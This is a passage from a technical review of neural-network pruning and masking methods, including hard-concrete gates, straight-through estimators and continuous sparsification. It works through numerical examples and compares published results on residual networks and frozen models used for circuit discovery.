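Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. For example, with a target of 0.5, a current density of 0.9 and η = 0.001, λ grows by 0.0004 per step. It keeps growing until the penalty closes enough gates to bring the density down to the target. Because the density has an exact formula, sampling noise does not directly enter this update.

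By the time the density reaches the target, λ may have grown so large that it continues to close gates. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset λ to 0 whenever the constraint is satisfied. The density may then rise slightly above the target, but λ grows again and brings it back down. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) replaces the simple update with one that also responds directly to the current violation, and tests it on hard-concrete gates in ResNet-18.

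Gallego-Posada and colleagues also note that a constraint can produce model sizes that no fixed λ can. Suppose the loss is 0 with two components, 0.6 with either one alone and 1 with neither. With a penalty of λ per kept component, keeping one is better than keeping both only if λ is above 0.6, and better than keeping neither only if λ is below 0.4. No λ meets both conditions, but limiting the number of components to one would select a single component.

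With a limit on the expected number, however, the best solution can be a mask that leaves some gates random, which is never necessary with a fixed penalty on binary gates. For example, tossing a fair coin for each of these components also keeps one on average, and the average loss is 0.55, which is better than the 0.6 from keeping exactly one. In the digit-recognition networks that Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained, the gates ended up concentrated at 0 and 1, so this may seldom matter in practice.

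The share of weights kept can also differ from the target share of gates. If 80% of the units in one layer and 70% in the next remain, only 56% of the weights between them remain.

### A failure on residual networks

The finding that Savarese and colleagues cite, that these gates could not sparsify a residual network, comes from *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019). Gale and colleagues compared three methods in more than 4,000 experiments on a translation transformer and ResNet-50, a residual network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The methods were hard-concrete gates, with one gate per weight; magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero; and variational dropout, which learns how much noise each weight tolerates and removes the weights that tolerate the most.

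On the transformer, hard-concrete gates and variational dropout produced the best models at low to moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning did better when few weights remained. Training with magnitude pruning was also 1.24 times as fast as training with hard-concrete gates.

The gates failed on ResNet-50, which reaches an accuracy of 76.69% without pruning. Gale and colleagues tried 320 settings, combining four starting logits, 20 values of λ and four combinations of other regularisers. The models either kept full accuracy and lost no weights, or became sparse and did no better than random guessing. Training looked normal until the penalty began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed. It did not help to train for twice as long, start with more gates closed, or change τ or the rule for the final gates. The other methods pruned the same network successfully. With a refined schedule, magnitude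 pruning removed 80% of the weights and kept an accuracy of 76.52%, and variational dropout stayed above 70% with less than 4% of the weights.

Gale and colleagues also re-examined a result from Louizos and colleagues, who had reported that their gates reduced the expected computation during training of a Wide ResNet, a residual network with broader layers, without loss of accuracy. With one gate per weight, Gale and colleagues found similar training savings and an accuracy of 95.34%, against 95.45% without gates. But the final network had no zero weights. A gate that is 0 in 10% of draws reduces the expected computation during training, but it stays open once a fixed value replaces the random draws.

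### Later successes with structured gates

Gallego-Posada and colleagues had the same problem on a Wide ResNet with one gate per feature map, and traced it to the learning rate of the gates. At a rate of 0.1, which Louizos and colleagues had used, the gates' logits barely separated during training. The gates all kept similar values between 0 and 1, so none was 0 in the final network. Whenever a network trained at this rate did become noticeably sparse, its accuracy fell to chance, plausibly because logits that move together close useful and useless gates together. Raising the rate to 6 for the gates alone spread their values out, and many settled at 0 or 1.

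This diagnosis may also explain why Gale and colleagues' transformer succeeded. They trained it with Adam, which enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, but trained ResNet-50 with ordinary momentum, which does not. The two experiments also differ in architecture and data, so this evidence is only circumstantial.

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, caused the opposite error by closing too many gates. In the version that Louizos and colleagues use, each squared weight is multiplied by the probability that its gate is non-zero, so training can lower the penalty by closing gates. When the target was 70% open, about 60% of the gates in one layer closed instead of 30%. Gallego-Posada and colleagues fixed this by blocking the gradient from weight decay to the gates. This problem doesn't arise when the weights are frozen and have no weight decay, but a low learning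 rate can still slow the training of the gates.

With both changes and a density constraint, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives the resulting classification errors; the unpruned network's error is 23.90%. For comparison, they pruned a trained network by magnitude, layer by layer, and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

| Target share of gates open | Hard-concrete, one target for the model | Hard-concrete, one target per layer | Magnitude pruning per layer, fine-tuned |
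|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.68% | 24.97% | 24.68% |
| 70% | 25.53% | 26.98% | 26.14% |
| 50% | 27.51% | 27.89% | 29.16% |
| 30% | 29.65% | 31.71% | 34.74% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, since both prune every layer by the same proportion. Magnitude pruning is slightly better when most filters remain, and the gates are better when 50% or fewer remain. The middle column has higher errors than the column to its left in every row, which suggests that it helps to determine where to prune during training.

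These results show that hard-concrete gates can prune a large residual network, but under different conditions from the experiment that failed. Gale and colleagues gated individual weights and aimed to remove 50% to 98% of them, while Gallego-Posada and colleagues gated whole feature maps and closed at most about 70%. The later experiment also changed the learning rate, the weight decay and the form of the penalty, and did not include an ImageNet run with a fixed penalty. Gallego-Posada and colleagues also report success with one gate per weight, but on smaller image datasets.

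Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin (2018), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization*, gave each feature map a hard-concrete gate and multiplied the penalty by a factor that grows without limit as the network's size approaches a budget. The budget starts at the full size and shrinks during training, slowly at the beginning and end and quickly in the middle. They measure size on the network that would remain after pruning, so a gate that is only occasionally 0 does not reduce the measured size. They report reductions of up to 16 times without a significant drop in accuracy. However, they also trained the pruned network to imitate the original one, so these results are not due to the gates alone.

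### Other clipped-noise gates

Some later work keeps the hard-concrete gate and changes the penalty. Louizos and colleagues showed that their objective approximates a Bayesian one that also compares each gate's distribution with a prior, such as an expectation that 10% of gates are open. *Entropy-Regularized Probabilistic Gates for Sparse Model Discovery in Scarce-Data Federated Learning* (2026) includes this comparison as a KL divergence, with separate terms for the probability mass at exactly 0, the mass at exactly 1 and the distribution between them.

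Other researchers change the noise. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) criticises the logistic distribution for its heavy tails, which produce extreme draws more often than a normal distribution does and so raise the variance. Its alternative adds normal noise to a trainable number μ and clips the result:

z = min(1, max(0, μ + ε)), where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

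The probability that this gate is non-zero is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The gate has no sigmoid or temperature, and its derivative with respect to μ is 1 for an unclipped draw and 0 otherwise.

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the gate is 0 in 16% of draws, 1 in another 16% and in between in 68%, almost the same as a hard-concrete gate with ℓ = 0. The tails matter more when the gates are nearly closed. If both kinds are non-zero in 19.8% of draws, the hard-concrete gate is fully open in 1.0% of all draws and the normal one in 0.2%. Even then, the gradient noise is similar, at least when the loss is linear in the gate, with a standard deviation about 2.2 times the mean gradient for the hard-concrete gate and 2.0 times for the normal one. Louizos and colleagues had considered clipped normal noise but thought it imitated a binary gate poorly, because the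 underlying distribution has one peak instead of two.

In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) use the normal version to look for strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks of an untrained network that perform well without any weight training. Despite the title, their gate does not use the concrete relaxation of a Bernoulli variable. They freeze the random weights and give each one its own gate, with σ fixed at 0.5 and μ starting at 0.5. They train only the gates, using Adam, and then keep the weights whose μ is positive.

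On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy after the gates removed 90.5% of its random weights. Edge-popup, an earlier method that ranks weights by a trained score and uses straight-through gradients, has the same reported accuracy with 50% removed. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 83.1% with 91.5% removed. A small digit-recognition network reached 96% with 45% removed, and the image transformer Swin-T reached 80% with half removed, compared with 87.26% for a fully trained version.

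The ResNet results show that clipped-noise gates on individual weights can make a residual network very sparse while keeping its accuracy above chance, at least on small images. They are weaker evidence that this method is better than its rivals. Edge-popup removes whatever share of weights the user specifies, so its 50% figure is not the most it can remove. Tsayag and Lindenbaum cite the high variance of hard-concrete gates as a reason to prefer normal noise, but they did not run hard-concrete gates on the same networks.

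## What does a straight-through gradient do to a thresholded mask?

A straight-through mask is binary at every training step, unlike a hard-concrete mask. The program rounds each gate in the forward pass, then computes the gradient as if it had not rounded.

### One update by hand

For a gate with mask logit ℓ, the program computes

soft = sigmoid(ℓ)

hard = 1 if soft > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

z = stopgrad(hard − soft) + soft

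The function stopgrad leaves its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass the two soft terms cancel, so z equals hard. In the backward pass only the last term has a nonzero derivative, so dz/dℓ is the slope of the sigmoid, soft(1 − soft). Replacing soft with ℓ in the last line gives the identity version, whose slope is 1.

Suppose again that a component contributes (1 − z)² to the loss, and add a penalty of 0.5·soft. Keeping the component is the right choice, because removing it costs 1 and saves only 0.5. If its logit is −0.2, one update goes as follows:

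1. In the forward pass, soft is 0.450 and hard is 0, so the gate is closed and the loss is 1.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to z is −2(1 − z) = −2. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope of 0.248 gives a loss gradient of −0.495.
3. The penalty adds 0.5 × 0.248 = 0.124, for a total of −0.371.
4. With a learning rate of 1, the logit rises to 0.171, and the gate is open at the next step.

The true derivative of the loss with respect to ℓ is zero at −0.2, so the gate would have stayed closed without the substituted slope.

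The method is attractive because the network always runs with a binary mask, and one forward and one backward pass give a gradient for every gate. With a deterministic threshold, the loss at any training step is the loss of the mask that a researcher would save at that step, so there is no discretisation gap. However, the program still has to compute a component's normal output A(x) when its gate is 0, because the gate's gradient depends on A(x) − a.

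### Three methods with one name

In the lecture *Using noise as a regularizer*, from his 2012 online course on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton makes a network's units binary and random in the forward pass, but computes the backward pass as if they had given their usual smooth outputs. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit another of his lectures with a version that treats the threshold as the identity in the backward pass, which they named the straight-through estimator.

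Researchers now use the name "straight-through" for three kinds of gate. Bengio and colleagues draw a Bernoulli sample, which equals 1 with probability sigmoid(ℓ). Csordás and colleagues cite that work for a thresholded Gumbel-sigmoid sample, and *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites it for thresholds with no randomness. In the table, p is sigmoid(ℓ), u is a uniform random number, and s is the relaxed Gumbel-sigmoid sample at temperature τ.

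| Kind of gate | Equals 1 when | What is random | Slope in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic threshold | ℓ > 0 | Nothing | 1 or p(1 − p) |
| Bernoulli sample | u < p | One draw per gate | 1 or p(1 − p) |
| Thresholded Gumbel-sigmoid | s > 0.5 | One draw per gate | s(1 − s)/τ |

The Bernoulli and Gumbel-sigmoid gates both equal 1 with probability p in the forward pass, so they differ only in the backward pass. In the earlier example with p = 0.75, the Bernoulli gate has a sigmoid slope of 0.19 whatever the draw, whereas the two Gumbel-sigmoid draws at τ = 1 both open the gate but have slopes of 0.15 and 0.25. This extra variation comes from noise that did not change the gate's value.

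The two random versions can still have a discretisation gap because the final mask is fixed. Csordás and colleagues sample four to eight masks at each step and apply them to different parts of the batch to reduce gradient noise.

### The choice of backward slope

Bengio and colleagues got better results when the straight-through gradient used the identity than when it used the sigmoid slope. Their network recognised handwritten digits and had 2,000 hidden units, each with a gate that depended on the input image. A sparsity term kept about 10% of the gates open. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for a REINFORCE estimator and 1.60% for gates made of ordinary rectified linear units.

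Part of the identity's advantage may come from larger steps. For a gate that is open 10% of the time, the sigmoid slope is 0.09, so leaving the slope out multiplies the gradient by about 11. Bengio and colleagues generally used a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which does not compensate for the larger gradient. With Adam, the difference would probably be smaller.

The slope has a larger effect when the loss and the penalty use different ones. For example, suppose the loss falls linearly by 0.1 as a gate opens and λ is 0.5, so the component should be removed. At ℓ = 2 the sigmoid slope is 0.105. If both terms use that slope, the penalty gradient is five times as large as the loss gradient and the gate closes. If the loss uses the identity and the penalty is 0.5·sigmoid(ℓ), the loss gradient is −0.1 and the penalty gradient is only 0.05. The logit then rises, and training keeps the component even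 though its penalty is five times the reduction in loss.

The method of Csordás and colleagues has the opposite mismatch. Its penalty is proportional to the sum of the logits, so it pushes every logit down at a constant rate. The loss gradient, however, is multiplied by the slope of the Gumbel-sigmoid, which is usually small when a gate is firmly open or closed. The constant push keeps open gates from drifting far above the threshold, but a useful component whose logit has fallen very low may not come back, because the loss gradient may be too small to raise it.

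### Early masks on fixed weights

*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) used a deterministic threshold to adapt one image classifier to several new tasks. It froze the classifier's ImageNet-trained weights and gave each one a trainable score. A weight is kept if its score is at least 0.005, and the backward pass treats this threshold as the identity function. Every score starts at 0.01, so the network starts intact. Adam's learning rate for the scores was 0.0001, so removing a weight takes roughly 50 steps in a consistent direction. Starting with a random half of the weights removed worked poorly.

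The following classification errors are for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. All three methods also train a new output layer.

| New task | Output layer only | Mask on frozen weights | Full fine-tuning | Weights the mask removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 20.01% | 7.19% | 7.35% | 4.5% |
| Bird species | 36.49% | 20.99% | 21.30% | 14.1% |
| Painters | 49.53% | 29.91% | 29.84% | 34.1% |

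On VGG-16 the masks were about as good as fine-tuning. On the deeper ResNet-50 they were worse, with an error on the painter task of 28.67%, against 24.40% for fine-tuning. Much of this gap arose because Mallya and colleagues had not trained the network's normalisation parameters, which rescale activations. When they trained those as well, the error fell to 25.92%.

Mallya and colleagues did not penalize the number of open gates, so a weight that makes no difference keeps its starting score and stays in the network. The 95.5% of weights that remain for the flower task are therefore not all necessary for it, and these masks are not circuits. The masks also gave the network abilities it did not have before, which is another sign that choosing a mask is a form of training.

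In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues applied masks to networks with random, untrained weights. They called a mask a "supermask" if the masked network beat chance. To find one, they trained a copy of the network, kept the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, and reset those weights to their random initial values. The masked network reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 24% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10% on both). Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to 86% and 41%. Zhou and colleagues chose these masks by simple rules, without gradient descent on the gates, and then went on to train masks directly over frozen random weights.

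Csordás and colleagues tested whether their masks changed what a trained network computes by applying a trained mask to only about half of its layers. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked half should no longer work with the unmasked half. Accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large network trained to do two additions, which failed more often when they masked its early layers. They suggest that this network combined several redundant pathways and that the mask cut some of them in half. Their tasks were subsets of what the networks had originally learned, so a new computation was less necessary than in *Piggyback*.

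### What a removed component receives

In *Piggyback*, the gradient for the gate on a weight w is the gradient at the weight's output, multiplied by w and by the weight's input. This product does not include the gate's value, so a closed gate still receives a gradient, and the component can return if reopening it would lower the loss. A deterministic straight-through gate receives a loss gradient at every step, unlike a hard-concrete gate, which receives none while it is clipped at 0. If the straight-through gradient includes the sigmoid slope, it is about 38 times weaker at ℓ = −5 than at ℓ = 0.

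The factor w also makes the gradient larger in layers with larger weights. Mallya and colleagues found that starting all the scores at the same value and using Adam, which evens out these differences, gave about 2% higher accuracy than the alternatives. For attention heads or edges, the size of A(x) − a has the same effect, so a component with a large output can cross the threshold sooner than an equally important one with a small output.

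A closed gate gets no useful gradient if its component is useful only together with another whose gate is also closed. Suppose head A prepares information that only head C uses, and the loss is 1 − z_A·z_C. The slope is −z_C with respect to z_A and −z_A with respect to z_C, so both slopes are 0 when both gates are closed, and the penalty keeps pushing the logits down. A deterministic mask cannot leave this state, even though opening both gates would reduce the loss from 1 to 0. With Bernoulli gates at p = 0.1, C is open in one draw in ten, and in those draws the slope with respect to z_A is −1. This is a reason to start with every gate open, and to prefer random gates if components depend strongly on each other.

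### Gates that flip near the threshold

The gate in the first example opened when its logit rose to 0.171. With the gate open, the loss (1 − z)² has a slope of 0, so only the penalty moves the logit. The logit falls to 0.047 and then to −0.078, where the gate closes. The loss gradient returns and raises the logit to 0.297, and the cycle starts again. From then on the gate is open for about three steps out of four. The final mask depends on when training stops, and at about a quarter of the steps it omits a component that should stay.

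*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) describes the same mechanism in networks whose weights are rounded to a few allowed levels during training. When the best value lies between two levels, the gradient pushes the underlying weight down when it is above the threshold and up when it is below. If the levels are s apart and the best value is d from the nearer one, the push towards the nearer level is s/d − 1 times as strong as the push away from it. For the gate, the levels are 0 and 1, and the best continuous value is 0.75, which minimizes (1 − z)² + 0.5z. With s = 1 and d = 0.25, the ratio is 3, so the gate is open three times as often as it is closed.

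Lowering the learning rate makes the logit move less, but the gate still flips between 0 and 1. In this example, it flips for any λ between 0 and 2. Over the same range, an L1 penalty leaves a gate partly open, whereas the straight-through gate spends part of its time at 0 and the rest at 1.

Bernoulli gates behave differently. When both terms use the sigmoid slope, the average gradient is zero at a keep probability of p = 0.75, so p settles near that value and a final threshold of 0.5 correctly keeps the component. At λ = 1.5, where the component should be removed, p settles near 0.25 and the same threshold removes it. The draws still vary from step to step, but the logit reflects their average effect.

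In this example, the gradient pushes an open gate towards closing, although closing it is the wrong choice. This also limits a claim by Bengio and colleagues, who acknowledge that the estimator is biased but state that it has the right sign for a single layer of binary units. The sign is certain to be right only if the slope of the whole objective has the same sign everywhere between 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the sign is less reliable when a gradient passes through several layers of binary units. Masks mostly avoid this problem because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, each path from the loss to a logit crosses only one threshold.

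Several gates can also flip together. In the earlier pair of interchangeable heads, the loss is (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B). If both logits start equal, they receive identical gradients, and the gates open and close together. If one logit starts slightly higher, the other gate closes first. The slope of the loss with respect to the closed gate is then 0 as long as the other head is open, so the penalty pushes the closed gate's logit further down, and the head that started higher is kept.

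Flipping may be less harmful when the weights are training too. In *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025) induced oscillations while training ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. At three or more bits per weight, this matched the accuracy of standard training with rounded weights, and the networks kept most of their accuracy at higher precisions. The benefit probably does not extend to circuit search, where the model is frozen and cannot adapt to the oscillations.

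Some evidence suggests that the final mask is stable for random gates on frozen weights. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a small image classifier and a pair of classes. On average, 93% of the weights kept by either mask were in both. This is stronger evidence of stability if the masks are small, because two unrelated masks would overlap by 82% if each kept 90% of the weights, but by 11% if each kept 20%.

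### A comparison with Gumbel-softmax

Ito and colleagues directly compare straight-through training with Gumbel-softmax. They designed a very small transformer to evaluate nested expressions in logic and arithmetic. In their work, a "circuit" is the tree of operations in such an expression, not a subset of a network's components. Many of the model's parameters must be discrete. For example, the query and key matrices, which determine how attention moves information between positions, contain only zeros and ones. Ito and colleagues train these with a deterministic threshold and the sigmoid slope. For the parameters that count parentheses, which can be −1, 0 or 1, they use the identity instead of the sigmoid slope.

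They trained on expressions with one or two levels of nesting. Straight-through training converged in all ten runs on arithmetic and in nine of ten on each of the other two tasks. The models they then tested were 100% accurate on expressions with up to 30 levels. Training with Gumbel-softmax was "considerably less stable" and did not reliably reach the exact solution. They give no figures for this comparison and suggest a dedicated study.

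A plausible explanation is that the model has to get every discrete parameter right at the same time and applies the same layer repeatedly, so noise in a few parameters can spoil the whole calculation. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, however, soft samples did better than rounded ones.

Ito and colleagues trained a model from scratch, while a search for components starts from a network that already works. Most gates in such a search can start open, and many masks may be good enough, so training doesn't have to find a single exact solution from random starting values. Their result is a reason to test deterministic gates alongside random ones, but it does not show which would select better components from a trained model.

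## How does continuous sparsification avoid random sampling?

A thresholded mask can also do without random noise, but its backward pass uses the slope of a function that the forward pass did not compute. Continuous sparsification uses the same smooth gate in both passes and makes it steeper during training until it is almost a step. Savarese and colleagues define the gate as

z = sigmoid(ℓ/τ)

and minimise

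L(z) + λ·Σ sigmoid(ℓᵢ/τ)

The penalty is the sum of the gates, so at τ = 1 it is an ordinary L1 penalty on soft gates. As τ approaches 0, each gate approaches 1 if its mask logit is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the sum approaches the number of open gates. This is a continuation method, which starts with a smooth problem that gradient descent can handle and gradually turns it into the binary one, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

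### The algorithm

The inverse temperature 1/τ starts at 1 and grows by a constant factor at every step. Savarese and colleagues recommend a final value of 150 to 200. With T steps per round and a final value of 200, the algorithm is:

1. Set every mask logit to the same starting value ℓ₀, and set 1/τ to 1.
2. Run the network with the gates sigmoid(ℓ/τ), and update the weights and mask logits by gradient descent on the objective above.
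3. Multiply 1/τ by 200^(1/T). Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 1/τ reaches 200.
4. If another round follows, replace each mask logit with ℓ/τ or ℓ₀, whichever is smaller. Set 1/τ back to 1 and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, set each gate to 1 if its mask logit is positive and to 0 otherwise.

Step 4 treats kept and removed components differently. Suppose ℓ₀ is 0.1 and 1/τ reaches 200 by the end of a round. A component that ends the round at ℓ = 0.3 has ℓ/τ = 60, so its logit is reset to 0.1 and it could still be removed in the next round. A component that ends at ℓ = −0.04 has ℓ/τ = −8 and starts the next round with −8 as its logit, so its gate starts at 0.0003 and will almost certainly stay closed. If 1/τ stayed at 200 instead of being reset, most mask logits would receive almost no gradient in the new round.

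Step 5 guarantees a binary mask. Savarese and colleagues found that numerical rounding alone made the gates binary if 1/τ reached about 500. When 1/τ is 200, a gate is still between 0.05 and 0.95 if its mask logit is within 0.015 of zero, and the final step can then change the network's output.

### Why gates become sensitive and then freeze

The derivative of the gate with respect to its mask logit is

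dz/dℓ = z(1 − z)/τ

Lowering the temperature increases the factor 1/τ but also pushes z towards 0 or 1, which shrinks z(1 − z). For ℓ = 0.05, the derivative is about 0.25 when 1/τ is 1. When 1/τ is 20, the gate is 0.73 and the derivative is 3.9. When 1/τ is 200, the gate is 0.99995 and the derivative is 0.009.

The derivative peaks when 1/τ is about 1.54/|ℓ|, so it peaks earlier for gates farther from the threshold. The table shows when this happens if the mask logit stays fixed and 1/τ rises from 1 to 200. Negative logits give the same results.

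| Distance of ℓ from 0 | Most sensitive after | Derivative at that point | Derivative falls below 0.01 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% of training | 0.45 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 1.1 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 4.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 22 | Not before the end |

A component with a clearly positive or negative mask logit is therefore settled by the middle of training, while borderline components can still switch near the end. A higher final value of 1/τ makes every gate freeze earlier. The learning rate also matters because it scales each update. In one set of experiments, Savarese and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value 66% of the way through each round, just after gates with logits of ±0.05 are most sensitive.

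These figures apply to ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, a mask logit can keep moving after its derivative has become tiny, and a borderline gate can still switch late in training.

How quickly a gate freezes also depends on the choice of a sigmoid. Savarese's doctoral thesis, *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025), lists other S-shaped functions that he has not tested, including one based on the arctangent. At ℓ = 0.05 and 1/τ = 200, an arctangent gate would have a derivative of 0.63, about 70 times that of the sigmoid. Its value would be 0.97, which is further from 1 than the sigmoid's.

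### Results on image networks

Savarese and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. They gave each weight its own gate and trained the weights and masks together. For ResNet-20, a small residual network, they looked for the sparsest version whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within two percentage points of the full network's.

| Method | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Continuous sparsification | 94.4% |
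| Gradual magnitude pruning | 86.0% |
| Network Slimming, adapted to single weights | 85.0% |
| One-time magnitude pruning | 80.0% |
| Hard-concrete gates | 13.6% |

Continuous sparsification leaves 60% fewer weights in the network than gradual magnitude pruning, which removes weights in stages during training. Its advantage over hard-concrete gates is far larger, even though Savarese and colleagues sampled several masks for that method and kept the best.

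Part of that gap may come from the training settings. The networks used an initial learning rate of 0.1. If the hard-concrete gates did too, that rate was probably too low for them, judging by later results from Gallego-Posada and colleagues. Continuous sparsification worked well under this training recipe, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the noise.

The method also worked on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, where Gale and colleagues had failed to sparsify the network with hard-concrete gates. The table compares its accuracy with gradual magnitude pruning and with STR, which learns the cutoff below which a weight becomes zero. The shares of weights removed differ by up to half a percentage point within a row.

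| Weights removed | Continuous sparsification | Gradual magnitude pruning | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 72.4% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| About 98% | 70.0% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| About 99% | 66.8% | 44.8% | 54.8% |

Savarese and colleagues caution that the methods used different learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs. But the differences in results at 98% and 99% are large, and the schedules seem unlikely to explain all of them.

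Continuous sparsification can also find subnetworks that match the full network's accuracy when retrained from weights saved early in training. On ResNet-20, it found one with 12.3% of the weights after five rounds. Iterative magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each round, needed 20.9% of the weights when it reset them between rounds and 16.7% when it did not.

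When continuous sparsification and magnitude pruning each removed 94.19% of VGG-16's weights, continuous sparsification pruned the first layers roughly twice as aggressively. Two masks of equal size can therefore suggest different conclusions about which layers matter most to a network.

### The starting logit matters more than the penalty

λ is meant to control how many components remain, but when Savarese and colleagues varied it from 0 to 10⁻⁸ on ResNet-20, sparsity and accuracy changed little in most settings. Raising the starting logit from −0.3 to 0.3 strongly and consistently increased the number of weights that remained.

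The size of the penalty gradient explains this. At λ = 10⁻⁸, the penalty can lower a mask logit by less than 0.001 over a whole round, assuming that the logits use the same learning rate and momentum as the weights, which is too little to move a logit from 0.05 to below zero. The starting logit therefore determines what happens to a component that the loss hardly affects. If the logit starts at −0.2, the gate closes as the temperature falls, even with no penalty, and the component is removed unless the loss raises the logit above zero. If it starts at 0.05, the gate opens and the component is kept unless the loss lowers the logit below zero.

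This makes it hard to interpret the results as solutions to the L0 problem. The starting logit does not appear in the objective, so a method that reliably found the best mask for a given λ would return masks of about the same size whatever the starting logit. But the range of λ was very narrow, and a much larger penalty could have more influence.

A researcher who wants a particular number of components therefore has to search over starting values. Savarese and colleagues suggest a binary search, since the share of weights kept rises steadily with ℓ₀. They used 11 starting values to produce networks of different sizes, which took 4,675 epochs in total, while iterative magnitude pruning produced 30 sizes in 2,550 epochs. Continuous sparsification was faster only if all the runs were done in parallel.

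They also tried removing a fixed share of the weights with the lowest mask logits in each round. This gives direct control over size, but the resulting subnetworks were considerably worse than those from the original algorithm.

### An exact gradient of a different objective

Savarese and colleagues argue that a deterministic gate avoids the biased or noisy training that gradient estimators cause. They are right that the gates add no noise, since the same batch and parameters always give the same loss and gradient. The only remaining noise comes from the choice of batch.

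Whether the gradient is biased depends on the objective. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the smooth loss at the current temperature, but a researcher wants a good binary mask, and the two objectives can favour different changes. In the earlier example with a loss of (1 − z)² and λ = 0.5, the better binary choice is an open gate. But at z = 0.9, the slope of the smooth objective is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so gradient descent lowers z.

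Savarese and colleagues support their approximation with a limit. For any fixed weights and non-zero mask logits, the smooth objective approaches the binary one as τ approaches 0. Minimising this limit is therefore the same as solving the binary problem. But training minimises first, at a positive temperature, and lowers the temperature afterwards. Savarese acknowledges in his thesis that the order matters:

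min over ℓ of (limit of L_τ as τ → 0) ≥ limit as τ → 0 of (min over ℓ of L_τ)

Here L_τ is the smooth objective at temperature τ, and the minimum is also over the weights if they are being trained. The left side is the binary problem, and the right side is only a lower bound on it.

The two sides can differ, as in the example, where the smooth objective has a minimum of 0.4375 at z = 0.75 but the best binary gate gives 0.5. Lowering the temperature τ does not close this gap, because a smaller mask logit ℓ can always produce the same gate. A gate of 0.75 needs ℓ = 1.10 when 1/τ is 1 and ℓ = 0.0055 when 1/τ is 200. The Bernoulli objective has no such gap because it is linear in each keep probability.

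In this example the gate becomes binary only because gradient descent takes steps of finite size. Suppose 1/τ is 50, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gate is at 0.8, which corresponds to ℓ = 0.028:

1. The gradient is 50 × 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the mask logit falls by 0.08 to −0.052 and the gate drops to 0.07.
2. The gradient is now about −4.3, so the logit rises to 0.38 and the gate is 1 to eight decimal places.
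3. The derivative of the gate is now almost zero, and the gate stays open.

With a learning rate of 0.001 at the same temperature, the gate would have settled at 0.75. The large steps led to the right choice here, but a step that takes a useful component's logit far below zero would make its gate just as hard to change.

Continuation methods usually rely on extra conditions, of which Savarese names two: Γ-convergence and equi-coercivity. Together, they roughly ensure that the best solutions of the smooth problems stay bounded and lead to a best solution of the final problem. He doesn't prove that neural networks meet these conditions, and he leaves the method's convergence to future work.

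Even if the gap were zero, gradient descent might not find the minimum at each temperature. Savarese identifies this as a second source of error, because the problem becomes harder as the gates sharpen but the algorithm doesn't take more steps to compensate. An exponential schedule spends the same number of steps on every doubling of 1/τ, about 11 epochs in the 85-epoch rounds. Two gates that start equal and always receive equal gradients stay equal, as they do with deterministic thresholds.

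### Would the results carry over to frozen language models?

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses continuous sparsification on frozen vision and language models because of the method's pruning results, though those results came mostly from training weights and masks together. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also uses the method on transformers.

Joint training may be a large part of why such methods work. *Mask in the Mirror* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2024) studies networks in which each effective weight is the product of a trainable weight w and a trainable multiplier m. For a given slope of the loss, gradient descent changes this product at a rate proportional to m² + w². The product therefore changes 100 times as fast when both numbers are 1 as when both are 0.1, so large effective weights adjust quickly while small ones hardly grow. The paper shows that, with suitable weight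 decay, this behaviour increasingly resembles an L1 penalty as training proceeds and favours solutions with few large weights.

In a frozen model w is fixed, so the weight and multiplier can no longer reinforce each other. The analysis does not transfer exactly to continuous sparsification, because it allows the multiplier to be any real number, while continuous sparsification uses a sigmoid between 0 and 1. Jacobs and Burkholz also note that their theory does not cover one mask per neuron, so it offers little support for masks over whole attention heads. Still, the analysis gives a specific reason to expect weaker results when only the mask can change.

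In one experiment, Savarese and colleagues froze the weights of a randomly initialised six-layer image classifier and trained masks over them. They compared continuous sparsification with Bernoulli gates trained by straight-through gradients. Continuous sparsification reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the weights or fewer, while the Bernoulli version found no competitive mask that removed more than half. Continuous sparsification can therefore work without weight training, and it did better than sampling in this test. But the two versions used different optimisers and learning rates, and the goal was to create an ability in a random network, not to find the components behind an existing ability.

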